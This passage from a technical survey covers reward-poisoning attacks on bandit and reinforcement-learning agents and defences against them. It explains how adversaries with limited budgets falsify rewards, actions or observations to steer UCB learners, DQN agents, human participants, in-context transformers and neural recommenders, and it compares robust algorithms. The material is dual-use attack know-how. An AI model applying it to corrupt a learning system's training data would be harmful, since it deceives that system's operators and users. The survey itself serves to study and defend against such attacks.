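This attack is limited because every recorded reward comes from a real article. On the original two-article site, the adversary can replace A only with B, which makes the two look equally good. The site then picks A in about half of the 100,000 rounds, so the adversary has to replace about 50,000 choices. If the site also has a third article with a click rate of 0.05, the adversary can show that one whenever the site picks A. UCB then picks A about 940 times and B about 98 per cent of the time.

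An adversary who doesn't know the click rates can estimate them during the attack. Liu and Lai's attack substitutes the action whose mean could plausibly be lowest, given its record so far and allowing for chance. Against UCB, it needs on the order of log T replacements if the target isn't the worst action. If the target is the worst action, Liu and Lai prove that no attack with a budget of order log T can limit the other actions to about log T rounds.

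The same paper also gives a defence for a learner that knows an upper limit C on the number of replacements. The learner tries each action 2C times and then follows UCB with a larger bonus. Each replacement can change an action's recorded total by at most about the difference between the best and worst means, so the extra bonus is proportional to C/N after N tries of that action. Regret over T rounds is of order log T or C, whichever is larger. In simulations with ten actions and 10 million rounds, C was set to 3,000 and the adversary made up to 2,000 replacements. After spending its first 60,000 rounds trying every action equally, the learner performed almost as well as UCB does without an attack.

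Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, extend the attack to MDPs. An obvious approach is to swap the best action with the target whenever the agent picks either. The agent learns to pick the target, but the environment keeps carrying out the best action, so the agent loses no reward and the adversary has to intervene almost constantly. Their attack instead leaves target actions alone and replaces every other choice with the action that would be worst if the agent followed the target policy afterwards. The expected number of non-target choices is then at most

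(agent's clean regret) / (smallest lead of the target over the worst action)

where the minimum is over all states and steps. An adversary who does not know the MDP makes this replacement with probability 1/H and otherwise carries out the target action. It thereby collects enough data on the target policy to estimate which actions are worst. Against UCB-H, a version of Q-learning with exploration bonuses, the budget is still of order log T, although the constant grows steeply with H.

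States can help this adversary. On the three-page site, it can let the reader reach page 3 and then replace A with B, which has a click rate of only 0.05 on that page. Page 3 then looks poor, so the site shows B on page 1. The learner that explores 5 per cent of the time reaches page 3 only about 250 times in 100,000 visits, so the adversary needs at most 250 replacements, even though B is the worse article and there is no third one. In the bandit, the adversary needed 50,000 replacements and achieved only a tie.

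### Defences, and the adversary each one assumes

A bandit is an MDP with one state, so an agent with clean regret of order √T still has a breaking budget of about √T against an action-aware adversary with an unknown budget. Better guarantees are possible only against a weaker adversary. On the three-page site, erasing six clicks is enough because the adversary sees when the site shows A. An action-blind adversary would have to erase about 50,000 clicks, as in the bandit.

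*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee against an adversary who can corrupt transitions as well as rewards. Before each episode, this adversary sees the probabilities of the agent's actions but not the actions themselves, and can replace the whole MDP for that episode. Here C is the number of corrupted episodes.

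The elimination rules that withstand tampering in bandits don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning with states. An agent that chooses evenly among the surviving actions on every page shows A on only one visit in eight. With 20 pages, it would show A on about one visit in a million. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of such a rule can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

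Their solution keeps the exploration bonuses and adds the fast and slow copies from the 2018 bandit rule by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme. In an MDP, a slow copy might follow a different route and learn nothing about the states the fast copies visit, so the agent sometimes switches to a slower copy in the middle of an episode. For example, if a fast copy has led a reader to page 2, a slower one may take over there and learn what page 3 is worth.

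Worst-case regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C², leaving out the numbers of states, actions and steps. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces this to √T + C², but its method takes too much computation to be practical. Rangi and colleagues note that this bound also holds when the adversary sees the agent's actions. The bound therefore has the best possible form for an action-aware adversary with an unknown budget.

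*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduces the corruption term to C without the agent knowing C. The adversary can use only past episodes to decide what to change. The method, COBE, runs copies of a learner that each assume a different corruption level, and rejects a level when its copy's reward falls too far below that of a copy assuming more corruption. A refined version has regret of order C plus the smaller of √T and 1/gap, where the gap is between the best and second-best policies.

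The next table compares these bounds for T = 100,000 and C = 100, without constants or logarithms. The papers count corruption slightly differently, so only large differences between the bounds are meaningful.

| Defence | Bound | Value | What the adversary sees before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 42,000 | The agent's action probabilities |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms* | √T + C² | 10,300 | The chosen action |
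| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 420 | Past episodes only |

Newer work has not improved on √T + C in general. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a lower bound that matches it. Two more 2026 papers improve the bound for problems with clear gaps, when the adversary can change only the losses and must do so before the episode. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) proves regret of order U + √(UC), where U grows as (log T)² and is larger when the gaps are small. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for an agent that must learn the transitions but sees the losses of all actions afterwards. As with Tsallis-INF, the square root depends on how one measures regret. When Wei and colleagues restate an earlier bound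 of this form for regret on the genuine rewards, the corruption term becomes C.

Work on action-aware adversaries usually assumes that the learner knows C. The near-optimal rule from Di and Gu makes this assumption, but it covers linear bandits, which have no states. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that receives one yes-or-no human label per episode. The adversary sees each true label and can flip up to C of them. The agent knows an upper limit on C but can't ask for the same label again. It sets each label's weight before seeing the label, so the adversary can't increase that weight by flipping the label.

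All the bounds that include C become useless when the adversary can change every episode. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can still have regret that grows more slowly than T, even if the adversary chooses new transitions and losses for each episode. The adversary knows the agent's algorithm but must fix all its choices before the first episode. The agent also has to base its actions on everything it has seen in the episode, since an early state may reveal which transitions the adversary chose. Regret is of order

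√( (states per step × actions)^H × T )

and they prove that no agent can do better in general. With ten states per step, two actions and ten steps, this bound is smaller than T only after about 10 trillion episodes.

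## Experiments on trained agents and people: does more exploration help?

The proofs about states cover agents that keep a table of values or use a fairly simple formula. For agents built on neural networks, and for people, most of the evidence comes from experiments. Many of these experiments give the adversary a fixed share of rounds, picked at random, rather than a total budget to use wherever it chooses. Extra exploration helps much less against an adversary limited in this way.

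### A maze where low exploration worked better

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) reports the clearest result against exploration. Its agents used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose estimates account for the agent's random moves. Each agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles to reach a goal 20 to 25 steps away. Goals were worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and every other step was worth 0. One move in ten went in the wrong direction, and episodes lasted at most 500 steps. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the adversary flipped the sign of the reward with probability p.

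The adversary started at episode 1,000, after the agents had learned a route. At p = 0.3, every agent's performance dropped within a few episodes. Epsilon-greedy agents with a low ε then partly recovered, but softmax agents did not. Above p = 0.4, all the agents lost their routes.

However, the agent with no exploration also lost its route at p = 0.3. A simplified calculation for the last move before a goal worth 1 suggests why. After each visit, the agent's new estimate is 0.875 times the old one plus 0.125 times the recorded reward. At p = 0.3, the estimate averages 0.4, and three flipped rewards in a row push it from that average to below zero. Any three consecutive visits have a 2.7 per cent chance of this, so it will eventually happen. The greedy agent then prefers moves with an estimate of zero and stops entering the goal, so it never corrects the error. With a little exploration, it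 would sometimes enter the goal again and could correct its estimate.

The same calculation shows that consecutive flips do so much damage because six visits are enough to turn an estimate of 1 negative if the adversary flips every reward. Majadas and colleagues found that at p = 0.3 the adversary needed more than 1,000 flips to ruin the agents with the highest exploration rates, but at p = 0.7 it needed fewer than 400 to ruin any agent that was following a learned route. It needed the fewest flips when it attacked in every episode.

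### Why this need not contradict the bandit results

A version of this attack on the two-article site shows how much the adversary's limit matters. Suppose the adversary flips each recorded result with probability p, turning clicks into non-clicks and vice versa. A's recorded click rate stays at 0.5, and B's rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6p. At p = 0.3, B's recorded rate is 0.38, so the site still learns to show A.

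Under this attack, the learners that show the other article 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the time have regrets close to the 1,500 and 300 they would have without it. Once the site has explored enough to find A, more exploration only adds to the loss. The adversary changes about 30,000 results, but if it could choose which ones to change, erasing 1,500 clicks would be enough to hold the 5 per cent learner at its capture limit.

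Exploration can dilute the corruption when the adversary has a limited budget, but not when it corrupts a fixed share of the data, because the corruption then grows in proportion to the data. When p is above 0.5, B looks better than A no matter how much the site explores.

The way Majadas and colleagues measure success also penalizes exploration. They score agents during training, counting random moves, and discount a reward by 5 per cent for every step taken to reach it. If we ignore obstacles, an agent that always tries to follow a 25-step route needs about 29 moves, because some go astray. If half its moves are random, it needs about 58, and the discounted value of a goal worth 1 falls from about 0.23 to 0.05, even without an attack.

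Random moves also make it harder to collect genuine rewards, because the agent has to make a series of good moves first, as on the three-page site. Majadas and colleagues similarly explain that agents with low exploration partly recover because they reach goals more often.

Softmax also struggles in a maze because good and bad steps can have similar values. Twenty-five steps from a goal worth 1, a step towards it is worth about 0.28 and a step away about 0.25. At a temperature of 0.1, the lowest setting tested apart from one close to zero, softmax picks the better step only about 1.3 times as often as the worse one, so the agent moves almost at random. Majadas and colleagues note that the temperature needs careful tuning.

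An epsilon-greedy agent whose ε fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes resisted attacks better than the agents with a fixed ε. With p below 0.3, its final route was only a few steps longer than the best one, even when the attack began in the first episode. At p = 0.3 or 0.4, its policy got worse once exploration had fallen substantially, and at p = 0.5 or above it never found its way. This agent made half its moves at random on average, so its success is poor evidence for keeping exploration low throughout training. It explored heavily while it was learning and stopped when random moves would only have lengthened its route.

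### Noise in the network instead of random moves

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network trained on stored past steps. A DQN usually explores with epsilon-greedy. An alternative, NoisyNet, adds random noise to the network's weights, learns how much noise to use, and always takes the action with the highest resulting value.

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) compared the two methods on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The adversary knew the network's weights and could alter the screen but not the score. Once the agent was playing close to its best, the adversary began altering each screen with probability p, changing pixels by at most 0.4 per cent of the brightness range to make the network pick a wrong action.

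Both kinds of agent recovered at p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, but neither recovered at p = 0.8 or p = 1 before the experiments ended. At the two lower rates, epsilon-greedy agents lost less at their worst point, while NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner. Performance fell almost steadily to a minimum before it improved. Behzadan and Munir suggest that, before performance can improve, the agent's memory must contain enough altered screens for the network to learn from them. The agents that recovered also played almost as well as before on unaltered screens.

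*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) compared NoisyNet and epsilon-greedy agents on three Atari games. The NoisyNet agents lost less performance to attacks both during and after training, and in Assault the attack during training hardly affected them. The 2017 study had found the opposite for attacks after training.

Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. In 2017, the agents tested after training had already trained under attack, and the epsilon-greedy agents had perhaps seen more altered screens before recovering. In 2018, the agents tested after training had trained on clean screens. The 2018 attack during training also used a copy of the network, because the adversary could not see the real weights. Noise in the weights makes such a copy less reliable, so NoisyNet may have done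 well because its network was hard to copy rather than because it explored better. Each study used only two or three games, so neither is enough to establish which method is safer.

*Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) argues that a DQN can recover only if the adversary alters fewer than half of its observations. In tests on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, agents recovered when the adversary altered observations at rates of 0.2 and 0.4, but not at 0.8 or 1. These results fit the limit but don't locate it precisely, because the tests included no rates between 0.4 and 0.8.

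They also propose an exploration rule that works like softmax in reverse. With probability ε, the agent explores, favouring the actions with the lowest estimated values. An adversary needed more alterations and did less damage against a CartPole agent trained this way than against one trained with epsilon-greedy. But the adversary's training had not finished after 100,000 steps, so a better-trained one might have done more harm.

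The rule would be a poor defence against false rewards on the two-article site. With ε = 0.1 and no attack, about 95 per cent of the exploratory picks would go to B, and regret would be about 2,900 instead of 1,500. If an adversary kept A's average just below B's, exploratory picks would split evenly between the two articles, and the adversary would still need to erase only about 1,500 clicks.

### Steering people with a fixed number of rewards

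Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether an adversary can steer people, not only algorithms. Each participant chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face after each rewarded choice. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. Neither square was therefore better overall, and a person who tossed a coin would choose the adversary's target square half the time, whatever the adversary did.

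The adversary was action-blind in each round, but it could use the earlier choices to predict the next one. To build it, Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate choices recorded without an adversary. They then trained a DQN to place rewards so that the imitator picked the target as often as possible. Training against the imitator avoided thousands of practice sessions with real people.

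| Who made the choices | Share of choices that went to the target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning agents | 73.4% |
| Network imitating Q-learning agents | 73.8% |
| 157 people | 70% |
| Network imitating people | 76.4% |

The adversary's main strategy was to place the other square's rewards in rounds when the participant would probably choose the target, so the participant never saw most of them. Against people, it usually began with a run of rewards on the target, then rewarded it only occasionally to save rewards for later. If someone tried the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, and the adversary learned to exploit this by placing a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

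More random choices would have uncovered more of the hidden rewards, but Dezfouli and colleagues did not vary exploration, so the experiment does not measure how much this would help. It does show that how well an attack works can depend heavily on the learner. The adversary trained on human choices got Q-learning agents to pick the target only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the one trained on Q-learning agents got the network that imitated people to pick it 58.1 per cent of the time. The universal attacks on low-regret learners make every other action look bad, which this adversary could not do because it had to assign 25 rewards to the other square.

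*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a later competition in which academic teams designed reward schedules for the same kind of task, using either mathematical models of choice or psychological principles. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of one entry, the organisers tested the schedules on 3,521 people. RaCaS did best, drawing 69.8 per cent of choices to the target, about the same share as the trained adversary in the earlier experiment. It used a fairly simple idea about what people find attractive, making the target's rewards follow a regular pattern.

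Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in tasks with little or no exploration. In one, participants had to press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one. An adversary that chose only the order of the symbols, without seeing any responses, raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In a ten-round investment game, another adversary repaid investors generously at first to gain their trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round.

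Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran similar tests on language models in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*. They used a two-option bandit task to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all now several generations old.

### Transformers that learn from a record of rewards

Newer work trains a neural network to act as the learning rule. A decision-pretrained transformer is trained on many bandit problems to predict the best action from a record of past choices and rewards. On a new problem its weights stay fixed and it learns "in context", from the growing record, so an adversary who falsifies the rewards in that record can steer it in the same way as UCB.

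In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained such a transformer on 200 bandit problems, each with its own adversary. The adversaries learned to reduce the transformer's true reward while the transformer learned to find the best action from the falsified records.

Each test problem had five actions with mean rewards between 0 and 1, had a noise level of 0.3, and lasted 500 rounds. In a random 40 per cent of rounds, the adversary added to the reward a fixed positive or negative amount that depended on the action. A penalty discouraged large changes. Choosing actions at random would give an average regret of about 167.

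| Learner | Regret without an attack | Regret under an adversary trained against this type of learner | Regret under random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Transformer, trained against adversaries | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |

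Without an attack, UCB's regret is nearly twice that of Thompson sampling. Against the adversaries trained on the robust transformer, UCB does only slightly better, with a regret of 104 compared with 106 for Thompson sampling. As in the maze, the same share of the data is false however often the learner tries an action, so trying it more often doesn't correct the learner's average for that action.

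Robust UCB discards the highest and lowest rewards for each action before averaging the rest, which only partly solves the problem. If all the false rewards for an action are very low, cutting 40 per cent from each end removes them but leaves only the lowest third of the genuine ones. The average of those is about 0.33 below the true mean, about twice the average gap of 0.17 between the best and second-best actions. The robust form of Thompson sampling also needed tuning. With the settings its designers recommend, including one based on the true amount of corruption, it did worse than the ordinary version.

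Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage partly to prior information about the problems. It can learn that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and what typical tampering looks like, and so discount rewards that don't fit. The classical rules in the comparison don't have this information. The result therefore supports using prior knowledge as a defence, but provides little evidence about how much to explore.

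The trained transformer is also less safe than the figure of 24.2 suggests. Random changes raised its regret to 38.7, the highest in that column, although they were not designed to hurt it. A transformer trained only against fixed changes had a regret of 88.1, close to that of the classical rules, when the adversary could adjust its changes during the run. Training against the adjusting adversary reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3, compared with 9.1 for Thompson sampling in the same tests.

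In tasks with states, the advantage was smaller. One task was a 5-by-5 grid with two hidden goals, one worth twice as much as the other. When each learner faced an adversary trained against its type, the robust transformer collected a reward of 242, compared with 225 for Q-learning and 144 for the transformer with ordinary training. Without an attack, the ordinary transformer did best with 307, while the robust one scored 267 and Q-learning 226. The attack therefore hardly affected Q-learning, but Q-learning had 100 episodes to learn each grid before the test.

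This kind of training also needs someone to supply the best action for every practice problem. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of those answers in the bandit problems with the second-best action, the robust transformer's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### False information about the user

Many recommendation systems use contextual bandits, which choose among options based on information about the user and the options. Neural contextual bandits predict each option's reward with a neural network and explore with UCB bonuses or Thompson sampling. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, attacked these bandits by slightly changing the information they receive in selected rounds.

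The adversary sees the information and the system's choices but not the rewards or the network. It trains its own model to imitate the system and uses that model to find changes that favour a poor option. It uses its own bandit algorithm, a form of UCB for continuous choices, to find the best balance between success in the current round and two ways of avoiding detection.

On data from the review site Yelp, its success rate depended on how the system chose:

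| System | How it chooses or defends itself | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | UCB bonus | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | UCB bonus based on the network's last layer | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS | Thompson sampling | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | Designed to resist corrupted data | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | UCB bonus, designed to resist corrupted data | 53.4% |

Telikani and Gandomi suggest that random choices make NeuralTS harder to attack. This fits the bandit theory, because the adversary has to change the information before the system makes its random draw. But their adversary's model imitates a UCB rule, so NeuralTS may seem harder to attack only because the model predicts it less accurately. An adversary with a model of Thompson sampling might do better.

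Compared with NeuralUCB, Thompson sampling lowered the attack's success rate by about 13 percentage points, and R-NeuralUCB lowered it by about 25 while keeping the UCB bonus. R-NeuralUCB was still far from safe. With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, its regret averaged 673 over three datasets. If the experiments used the same 0-to-1 reward scale as the analysis, the attacked rounds could account for at most 200 of that. The rest came from rounds without attacks, though some of it would have occurred even if there had been no attacks at all.
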